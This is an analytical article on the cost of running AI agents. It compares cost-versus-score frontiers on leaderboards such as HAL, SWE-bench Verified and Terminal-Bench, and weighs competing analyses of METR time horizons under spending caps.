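An agent processes its history again at every turn, unlike a model answering a single question. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2.55 million input tokens over 50 turns and 10.1 million over 100. At $5 per million tokens, this input would cost $12.75 for 50 turns and $50.50 for 100. If cached text costs a tenth of the usual price, the totals fall to about $1.73 and $5.95. Even with that discount, doubling the number of turns more than triples the cost.

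The number of turns depends heavily on whether the agent succeeds. The SWE-bench team (2025) found that most models solve a task well before 50 steps if they solve it at all, while a stuck agent continues until it reaches a limit. In *SWE-Effi* (2025), failed attempts by GPT-4o-mini in one popular harness used over four times as many resources as successful ones. A stronger model can therefore cost less on average just because it gets stuck less often.

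Repeating a run can also change its cost. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a 50-task subset, lists two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 that both scored 24%, but one cost $87 and the other $209. Costs vary even more between tasks. When Vals AI ran 48 coding tasks on two models, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 averaged $2.26 a task and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged $4.11, but individual tasks cost as much as $19.45.

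Which of two models costs less can even reverse between versions of a benchmark. In June 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* listed GPT-5.5 at $1.82 a task and Opus 4.8 at $0.88. By October, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* listed GPT-5.5 at $0.74 and Opus 4.8 at $2.41, in the same harness and on mostly the same tasks. A twofold difference in cost between two agents is therefore weak evidence about which is cheaper, unless it holds across several runs or benchmarks.

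### Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton built its leaderboard, usually called HAL, to make agent costs comparable. The 2025 paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. By March 2026, HAL had grown to 242 full runs of an agent on a benchmark, which cost about $46,000 in total according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

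Cheap models did well on HAL's frontier. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven of the nine benchmarks, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, at low effort, were each on it in four. Claude Opus 4.1, whose input tokens cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash's, was on it in only one. HAL's method helps very cheap models because its convex hull starts from zero cost and zero score, so the model with the most points per dollar is always on the frontier, however low its score.

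The researchers also compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, more reasoning gave an equal or lower score. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. For Claude models, "high" reasoning was limited to 4,096 tokens. The result is a good reason to test effort settings before paying for them, but it is weak evidence about the far larger allowances of 2026.

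HAL's dollar figures for coding are high because they leave out the discount for cached text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort scored 72% on the 50-task subset for $463.90, or $9.28 a task. Vals AI ran the model on the full 500 tasks in a simpler harness and measured 70% at $0.81 a task. Even with different harnesses, the missing discount probably explains much of the elevenfold gap in cost per task. Including it could also change which systems are on HAL's frontier.

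Princeton University's *CORE-Agent* page allows a comparison between dates. It covers CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of 45 published studies, and keeps the harness the same for all models. Sorting the models by release month gives the best score for a full run at each budget:

| Budget for 45 tasks | May 2025 | November 2025 | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.1% | DeepSeek V3.1, 20.0% | 4 |
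| $100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44.4% | 4 |
| $420 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35.6% | Claude Opus 4.1, 51.1% | 7 |

The largest budget gained the most tasks, but a difference of three tasks could easily be noise. Changing the harness had a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% for $169 in the standard harness and 77.8% for $87 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The team then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the Claude Code score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved.

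The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) can't extend this series into 2026 because, according to its website, the team has paused adding new models to concentrate on agent reliability. The website now covers 26,597 attempts.

### SWE-bench Verified in one minimal harness

The SWE-bench team built mini-SWE-agent to compare models without the influence of elaborate software. It gives each model only a command line and a description of the bug. On the official leaderboard, every model gets up to 250 steps and $3 per task. In August 2025, GPT-5 mini attempted all 500 tasks for $18 (3.6 cents each). It scored about five percentage points below GPT-5 at less than a fifth of the cost. The team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the harness are not necessarily comparable, which may affect comparisons with later results.

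Vals AI has used the same harness for nearly all of its 88 entries on SWE-bench Verified. It stopped testing new models in September 2026, when five were on the frontier:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version) | 88.8% | $0.01 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.0% | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 96.4% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 |

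Opus 5 solved three more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro and cost 13 times as much.

Sorting the entries by release date gives the frontier at three dates, six months apart. The gains are in percentage points, with logits in brackets.

| Budget per task | 1 September 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 1 September 2026 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | GPT-5 mini, 60.8% | GPT-5 mini, 60.8% | GPT-5.6 Luna, 93.0% | 0 (0) | 32.2 (2.1) |
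| $0.30 | GPT-5, 69.0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 75.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 96.4% | 6.0 (0.3) | 21.4 (2.2) |
| $2 | GPT-5, 69.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.8% | Claude Opus 5, 97.0% | 9.8 (0.5) | 18.2 (2.2) |

The gain was larger in the second half-year than in the first at every budget and on both scales. In the first half-year, the gain was largest at $2 a task and zero at 5 cents a task. In the second, the gains at all three budgets were almost equal in logits.

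The starting scores look about right. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* lists a score of 68.8% for GPT-5 in a different harness in August 2025. Vals AI has no result for Claude Opus 4 in the minimal harness, where the SWE-bench team found that it still outperformed GPT-5. Including Opus 4 might raise the first score in the $2 row, which would make the later speed-up larger.

Prices are less certain. At its launch price, GPT-5.6 Luna's 781,000 tokens per task would cost at least 7.8 cents, even if OpenAI had charged a tenth of the input price for every token. Vals AI reports 4 cents, which presumably reflects a later price cut or a deeper discount. The result doesn't depend on Luna, because GLM 5.3 Flash scored 92.0% for 2 cents. But if Vals AI also repriced older models, some of them may appear to fit a budget earlier than they did.

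The test itself is a more serious problem. OpenAI's audit implied that a model without lucky guesses or memorized solutions could score only about 84%, and scores at all three budgets passed that level in the second half-year. Counting only the rise up to 84%, the gains in that half-year would be 23 points at 5 cents, 9 at 30 cents and 5 at $2. The speed-up is still very large at 5 cents but small at 30 cents. At $2, scores reached 84% too soon to tell whether progress had sped up.

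DeepSeek V4 Pro adds to these doubts because it is second on SWE-bench Verified but 52nd of 76 on Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 board, where it scored 54.7% and Opus 5 scored 84.6%. Part of the difference may come from Terminal-Bench's time limits, which penalise slow models. But the two models are almost tied on SWE-bench, so a 30-point gap suggests that some of DeepSeek's SWE-bench score is specific to that test.

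### Growth in the odds of solving a task

A single growth rate doesn't show this change of pace. *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, published in August 2026, estimated that the odds of solving a SWE-bench Verified task rose 5.8-fold a year by fitting one straight line on the logit scale to 14 results. The results range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49% in October 2024 to Opus 5's 97% in July 2026, and mix companies' own figures with independent tests. The line explains 78% of the variation.

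The paper's milestones suggest that the best Claude score rose in three phases: at about 1.7 logits a year until May 2025, at 0.5 until November 2025 and at 3.4 until July 2026. This pattern matches the slow and fast half-years in the Vals AI data, though the last phase includes the same doubtful scores above 84%.

The paper also compared GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, with GPT-5.5, a flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks before Luna. Luna cost a fifth as much per token. In OpenAI's launch results, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work. Over all 23 tests that covered both models, however, it scored higher on nine and lower on 14. Luna was especially weak at recalling details from very long texts, scoring 41.3% on one such test, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5.

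Vals AI's independent results support the claim for coding. Luna scored 93.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 82.6% for GPT-5.5, and 79.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 76.4%, at a small fraction of the cost on both. So a lag of about three months seems right for many agent tasks, but not for everything a flagship can do.

The paper also found that "the mid tier is dead", but this holds less generally. In its comparison of 15 combinations of GPT-5.6 model and effort setting on Artificial Analysis' index, Luna or Sol dominated every setting of Terra, the middle model. Luna also dominates Terra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but neither model dominates it on SWE-bench Verified, where Terra's score and cost both fall between theirs.

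### Terminal-Bench and how far cheap models trail

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as training a text classifier that must reach a certain accuracy without exceeding a size limit. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, and an agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every check. The official leaderboard shows each entry's total cost. An entry dated 1 May 2026 scored 83.1% for $2,059. Five weeks later, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% for $553.

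Vals AI's version runs almost every model in one harness, Terminus 2, and provides a second comparison between dates:

| Budget per task | 1 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | Kimi K2.5, 42.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna, 79.0% | 37 points (1.7 logits) |
| $0.40 | Gemini 3 Flash, 53.9% | GPT-6 Sol, 83.1% | 29 points (1.4 logits) |
| $2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, 87.6% | 17 points (1.1 logits) |

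On this leaderboard, scores rose most at the smallest budget, even when measured in logits. Only a handful of its models date from before March, so the starting scores may be too low, and two dates aren't enough to show whether gains are accelerating. But scores haven't come close to 100% at any budget, and the large gain at 10 cents is consistent with the SWE-bench result.

Opus 5.5 held the record score and was fairly cheap, at 50 cents a task. It dominated GPT-6 Astra, at $1.34, and Claude Fable 5.1, at $3.07. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, cost three times as much as Opus 5.5, because it used 3.7 million tokens a task and Opus 5.5 used 270,000.

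The harness also affects a model's score and cost on these leaderboards. Opus 4.8 scored 71.9% for $2.41 in Terminus 2 and 69.7% for $0.97 in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, switching from Terminus 2 to Claude Code lowered its score by 2.8 points and its cost by about two-thirds. Both Opus 4.8 results could be on a frontier if no other model were cheaper, so a leaderboard that tests only one harness can miss a good way to save money.

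Cheap models look less impressive on harder tasks. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in 2026, has 74 longer and more varied tasks and plots cost against pass rate. All three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) were on the frontier. Sol scored 34.4%, slightly more than Fable 5's 33.8%, and cost about 40% less. Luna trailed Fable 5 by 8 points on version 2.1 and by nearly 20 on version 3.0. That gap also more than doubled in logits, from 0.5 to 1.1, so the increase isn't just an effect of the percentage scale.

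The pattern continues on the still harder Terminal-Bench-Science, where Opus 5 scores 30.0%, Sol 22.4% and Luna 3.3%, according to Terminal-Bench. A budget model that matches a flagship on a familiar benchmark may therefore fall far behind it on newer, longer tasks. Vals AI has since replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0 in its index.

### Other boards with a cost axis

*Checking my model vibes against SWE-Bench Pro* (2026), by the software firm nilenso, notes that SWE-rebench and the OpenHands Index publish cost and running time with their scores, while SWE-Bench Pro publishes only the records of each attempt. nilenso therefore calculated costs from those records. It compared two models only on tasks that both had submitted, so that neither would look cheaper because it had skipped difficult tasks.

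SWE-rebench publishes monthly results, so it is promising for a fixed-budget series. AI Productivity reports that in the February 2026 results, GPT-5.4 tied with the open-weight GLM-5, solving 62.8% of problems at 63 cents per problem. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* draws a cost-performance frontier for general agents that have not been tuned to a particular field. Artificial Analysis plots Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores against cost per task with a Pareto line. It also includes FrontierCode 2.0 in the cost per task of its Intelligence Index, but that figure combines the cost with those of eight other tests.

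Cost comparisons depend on what a leaderboard counts. Senior SWE-Bench, run by Snorkel AI, counts only output tokens, although much of an agent's cost comes from rereading input. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that the open-weight MiniMax M3 solved 21.1% of tasks for 9 cents each and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 18.1% for $2.53. On these figures, MiniMax M3 dominates and is 28 times cheaper. On Vals AI's SWE-bench board, which gives an overall cost per task, MiniMax M3 was about six times cheaper than Opus 4.7 and scored seven points lower.

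### How a budget cap hides progress

Every leaderboard has to stop an agent at some point, and the limit can lower the agent's score. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved by 12.1% when Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault in the tasks, including resource limits too tight for valid solutions. SWE-bench's $3 limit could also lower the scores of expensive models. Vals AI evidently doesn't apply that limit, since two models on its board average more than $3 a task.

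*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much such limits matter. The researchers gave models released between April 2025 and April 2026 far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. Six models attempted each task in the five main benchmarks ten times. When its history grew too long, a model summarised it and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each one was right.

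The table shows the average gain from extending the usual budget. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, because the study extended some budgets much further than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
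| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

According to the paper, scores on both coding tests improve little beyond the usual limits. That is true of SWE-Bench Pro, where another 14 million tokens barely raised scores. But Terminal-Bench's small gain came from a budget only 1.4 times as large, and all six models were still improving when they reached the new limit. All ten models tested on a set of hacking challenges, one of the study's two cybersecurity tests, were also still improving at the new limit.

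On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while newer models generally kept gaining at larger ones. A low cap would therefore hide more of the newer models' ability. Suppose an old model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million, and its successor scores 50% and 65% with the same budgets. A leaderboard capped at 1 million tokens would show 10 points of progress, compared with 23 at 10 million.

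This evidence is only suggestive. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the average gain of 11.7 points varied by about 11 points between models. The newest models also often started solving tasks with fewer tokens than older models, and they gained less from splitting a budget among ten separate attempts, so not every result favours them at large budgets. Tests with small budgets therefore measure some of their progress, but the amount they miss varies by benchmark.

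The study also examined why newer models improved on older ones. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on five they solved those tasks more consistently. They used significantly fewer output tokens on four, with no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On those two, reaching a given score would become cheaper mainly through lower token prices or fewer failed attempts.

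These scores are upper limits on what a buyer would get, because the study counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The study also set budgets in tokens rather than dollars, so the same budget of 10 million tokens could cost a few cents with one model and many dollars with another.

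The researchers recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. A single long run can supply these scores if evaluators record how much the agent had spent when it solved each task. The SWE-bench team did something similar in 2025, plotting score against cost at a series of step limits. GPT-5 improved little after 30 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept improving until about 100. The low end of such a curve may understate the score an agent could reach on a small budget, since an agent told its limit in advance can plan for it. Terminal-Bench 3.0 already tells agents how much time they have.

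## METR time horizons under a spending cap

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an AI agent can handle, in hours of human work, so they can be used to compare an agent's cost with a person's pay. Horizons have grown faster since reasoning models arrived, but METR's headline figures don't include cost. Since late 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this growth depends on ever-higher spending. With spending capped at a small share of what a person would cost, horizons have grown about as fast as they have without a cap. This doesn't show how fast they grow on a fixed dollar budget, because the cap rises with the length of the task.

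### From task results to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In symbols:

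**p(t) = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same function as in Epoch's index, so p is 50% when t equals the horizon, h.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and METR thinks someone who already knew the code would usually be faster.

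METR aims to measure the longest horizon a model can reach, so it gives each agent enough tokens for its performance to level off. Some models get barely enough and others get many times what they need, so the total cost of an evaluation is a poor guide to the cost of reaching a given horizon.

### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed calculating an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the length of that horizon. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster, the best agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen. Ord compared such agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

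He took his figures from a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. METR ran each model once with a large token allowance, then calculated its horizon at every smaller budget by counting runs unfinished at that point as failures. The chart plots each model's horizon against the budget per task, with both axes logarithmic.

On such a chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line with this slope that just touches the curve, which gives the model's lowest hourly cost. He called the point of contact the "sweet spot". To the right of it, the horizon grows more slowly than the budget. He put the "saturation point" where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

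At their sweet spots, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour, while o3 cost $40. A human engineer cost about $120. Costs were much higher near the plateaus, where Grok 4 reached $13 an hour. Multiplying some of Ord's other hourly figures by the task length gives the budget for a single task:

| Who does the task | Task length | Hourly cost | Budget for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
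| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | About $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

On these figures, GPT-5 needed about 25 times the budget to handle tasks 2.7 times as long. On two-hour tasks, it cost as much as the engineer and still failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. He expected practical uses of agents to fall further behind the published horizons. Record scores on question-answering tests have also become more expensive, which is consistent with his view.

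Ord acknowledged several weaknesses in this evidence. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, so he suspected the estimates were several times too high and warned against relying on the comparison with human pay. Some models give their answer only at the last moment, which produces a false plateau in the curve and then a jump. He also had data on only a few models and judged the relationship by eye, without plotting hourly cost against release date or fitting a trend. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called the result only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". He still expected the cost of running models to limit who could afford them.

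In his appendix, Ord looks at a second METR chart, published with an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which plots horizons against tokens. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller there, which supports his suspicion about the dollar figures. On small token budgets, o1 did better than the newer o3 and GPT-5, so progress at the plateau did not always bring progress on small budgets. The horizons are also uncertain. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide compared with the differences between many of the models on Ord's charts.

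### Agent costs as a share of human pay

A later reanalysis on the forum LessWrong used METR's public data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated each run's cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. It then divided this by the cost of paying a person to do the same task.

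For each model, the reanalysis covers successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's own horizon. The typical success cost about 3% of what a person would have cost. This share did not rise in newer models, although horizons grew from minutes to hours. Including failed runs raised it for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but hardly changed it for most other models. Within a single model's successes, the share fell as tasks got longer, probably because the few long tasks a model finishes tend to be the cheap ones, rather than because the model is more efficient on long tasks.

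The reanalysis also calculates an "affordable" horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a cap:

**p(pass and affordable) = p(pass) × p(affordable, given a pass)**

If a model completes 80% of tasks of a given length, and 70% of those successes cost less than the cap, its chance of succeeding within the cap is 56% and that length counts as affordable. The reanalysis fits the two probabilities separately because longer tasks are harder to pass, but successes on them are more often cheap relative to human pay.

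It then tracks this horizon from 2024 onwards, with no cap and with several caps ranging from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost. In every case the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grew 12- to 16-fold a year. At 80% reliability, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. Since 1/32 is about equal to the typical 3% share, the tightest cap must rule out roughly half of the successes near a model's full horizon. That cap therefore shortens horizons without slowing their growth. The tightest caps also remove some models from the trend, leaving fewer points to fit.

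The cost estimates are rough. METR recorded only total tokens for most runs, so the reanalysis assumes that half were input and half output. Estimates made this way matched the few exact costs available reasonably well. The reanalysis also uses one price per model, and OpenRouter charged twice Anthropic's own rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overpricing an older model this way could hide part of a rise in the cost share. Models also ran in different harnesses, but the harness differences would have to change costs many times over to produce or hide a noticeable trend.

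An appendix explains why Ord's hourly costs are so much higher. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but on METR's chart the model needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so successes on very long tasks raise it. Above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon comes from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Across the models, it gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times the typical cost of successes near the horizon.

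The mismatch in task length explains only a factor of about 2.5 in that GPT-5 example. Most of the remaining gap must arise because a cap has to cover the most expensive necessary run, which costs more than a typical one. A buyer who sets a $10 cap doesn't spend $10 on every task, so the reanalysis is right that Ord's figures overstate what an hour of agent work costs.

The 3% figure, however, understates the cost, because buyers also pay for failures. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and its failures cost four times as much as its successes, roughly the ratio *SWE-Effi* found for GPT-4o-mini. There is then one failure per success on average, which brings the full cost of each success to 15% of the human cost. That is still cheap if the buyer can tell which attempts failed without paying someone to check them all.

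### Longer tasks and heavier spending

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes between spending more on the same task and spending more because the task is larger. An engineer also costs eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, which doesn't mean the engineer has become less efficient. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of what a human would cost for the same task.

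His argument is easiest to follow on a chart with that fraction on the x-axis and the time horizon on the y-axis. The frontier rises almost vertically at a small fraction of human cost, because a model can do short and longer tasks for about the same fraction. Near the limit of the model's ability, the frontier bends to the right, as each further gain in task length requires a much larger fraction.

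A new model can change this line in two ways. It may extend the vertical part upward, so that buyers can get longer tasks done for the same small share of human cost. Or it may raise only the right-hand side, so that longer tasks become possible only at a much larger share.

Suppose an engineer earns $120 an hour and an agent can do one-hour tasks for $4, about 3% of the human cost. A successor that does four-hour tasks for $16 costs four times as much per task, but still about 3% of the human cost. If the successor instead needs $240 for a four-hour task, its share rises to 50%. Task length can keep growing while the share stays at 3%, but a 50% share can only double before the agent costs as much as the engineer.

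Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. He saw exceptions, such as AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where learning to use far more computation productively was probably a key advance. His charts use invented data, so they help interpret the evidence but don't add to it. The LessWrong reanalysis, which credits him with the ideas behind it, provides measurements, and the steady cost share it found fits his account well.

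Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some independent support to the idea that cost grows with task size. AISI tested agents with different token budgets, and The Decoder reports that agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. Newer models in the tests also gained disproportionately from larger budgets, which looks more like Greenblatt's second kind of shift, though both kinds can happen at once. The vertical part of the line may also be shorter in ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. An agent that has to work out what its client wants can spend a lot on wrong approaches, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

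### How long a high price lasts

In a reply to Ord published by Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that tasks can be expensive when models first become able to do them. He also agrees that reinforcement learning makes many of these tasks possible by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and that users then pay for those outputs every time. But he objects that Ord compared only models that were among the best at release, which leaves out how quickly the price of an existing ability falls.

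In the FrontierMath example described earlier, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score for about a third of the cost. Its tokens were roughly three times as expensive, but it needed far fewer of them at low effort. Anthropic likewise made Claude's reasoning much terser between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Ord predicted a wait between a task becoming possible and becoming affordable. Denain's rough estimate that prices fall 5- to 10-fold each year can be used to estimate how long that wait would last. Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 is 2.9 times an engineer's rate. Even if that figure were correct, the price of the same work would fall to the engineer's rate in about six to eight months. The wait would grow only if launch costs kept rising relative to human pay, with each tenfold rise adding between 12 and 17 months.

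Denain doubts that prices can keep falling this fast for every kind of work. Models below some size may not be able to act as capable general agents, however well developers train them. Small models trained on a larger one's outputs also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so part of the measured fall in prices may not carry over to real tasks.

### Why a share of human cost is not a fixed budget

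The reanalysis caps spending relative to human cost, so its cap is larger for longer tasks. With an engineer at $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 allows $3.75 for each hour of human work:

| Task length | Human cost | Cap at 1/32 | $3.75 as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $30 | $0.94 | 1/8 |
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.75 | 1/32 |
| 4 hours | $480 | $15 | 1/128 |
| 16 hours | $1,920 | $60 | 1/512 |

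If a model's affordable horizon is one hour and horizons double every three months, the best model a year later will have an affordable horizon of 16 hours. The spending cap for a task at the model's horizon will also rise 16-fold, from $3.75 to $60. An employer comparing agents with staff may be happy with that, since staff would have cost $1,920 for the same work, but someone with only $3.75 to spend can't afford the longer task.

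Models' cost could stay a constant share of human cost even if they made no progress on a fixed budget. If every model, old or new, spent 3% of human cost on each task it could do, $3.75 would buy about one hour's worth of human work from any of them. In a July note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) therefore treats the score at fixed spending and the cost relative to a human as separate measures. METR also gives a reason to expect uneven progress: newer models reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

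Falling prices could lengthen the tasks that $3.75 pays for. At Emberson and Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year, a one-hour task that costs $3.75 today would cost 29 cents in a year. If cost stayed proportional to length, $3.75 would then pay for a 13-hour task, and the fixed-dollar horizon would grow almost as fast as the relative one. But this assumes that a model cheap enough for the budget could do a 13-hour task. On Terminal-Bench, budget models fell further behind on the longer and harder versions.

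METR's public list can't show whether cheap models have caught up. Every model METR added between January and May 2026 was a leading model, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none was a budget model. A fixed-dollar frontier drawn from these data would therefore miss the systems most likely to be on it.

AISI does use a fixed cap, though in tokens, giving agents 2.5 million for each cybersecurity task, however long the task would take a person. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon under this cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, so its estimate of yearly growth rose from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later outpaced the faster trend.

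This is the best sign in the time-horizon data that progress sped up under a fixed token allowance. Spending can still vary under that allowance, because 2.5 million tokens cost $1.25 at $0.50 per million and $25 at $10 per million. If the newer models cost more per token, part of the gain came from higher spending.

### What the newer measurements change

METR's task suite is now too easy for anyone to extend the three-month doubling trend with confidence. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every three months, that interval covers about eleven months of progress. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The problem remained in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,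 2026) also described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

A cap can help make time horizons measurable by keeping success rates down. Without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI found success rates so high that it could not calculate horizons. But AISI considers that limit fairly low. It has used up to 100 million tokens in larger tests of hacking ability and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

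Errors in the human times affect the cost share more than the pace of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain estimates and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If METR's human times were too long by that much, the typical agent would cost 7% of human pay instead of 3%, and successful runs would still be cheap.

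The time scale may distort the pace, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed this flat stretch by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes. Some of the rapid doubling at the start of the capped series may therefore have required little improvement in ability. The flat stretch can't explain the later rise from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, in two and a half months, though both figures are noisy.

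The reanalysis fits only one line for each cap, so it doesn't test for acceleration directly. Cotra puts the uncapped pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, compared with about four under every cap since 2024. Unless capped horizons were already growing much faster than uncapped ones before 2024, which seems unlikely, progress also sped up when spending was capped at a small share of human cost. METR's newer data doesn't contradict that, but the newer horizons are too uncertain to show whether the pace has changed again.

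Ord's specific hourly rates have not held up well, but his broader complaint has. METR (2026) acknowledges that time horizons don't fully specify a budget. It says this matters little if agents stop improving well below human cost, and more if they are still improving when their cost reaches a person's. The group therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and above which the person achieves more for the same money.

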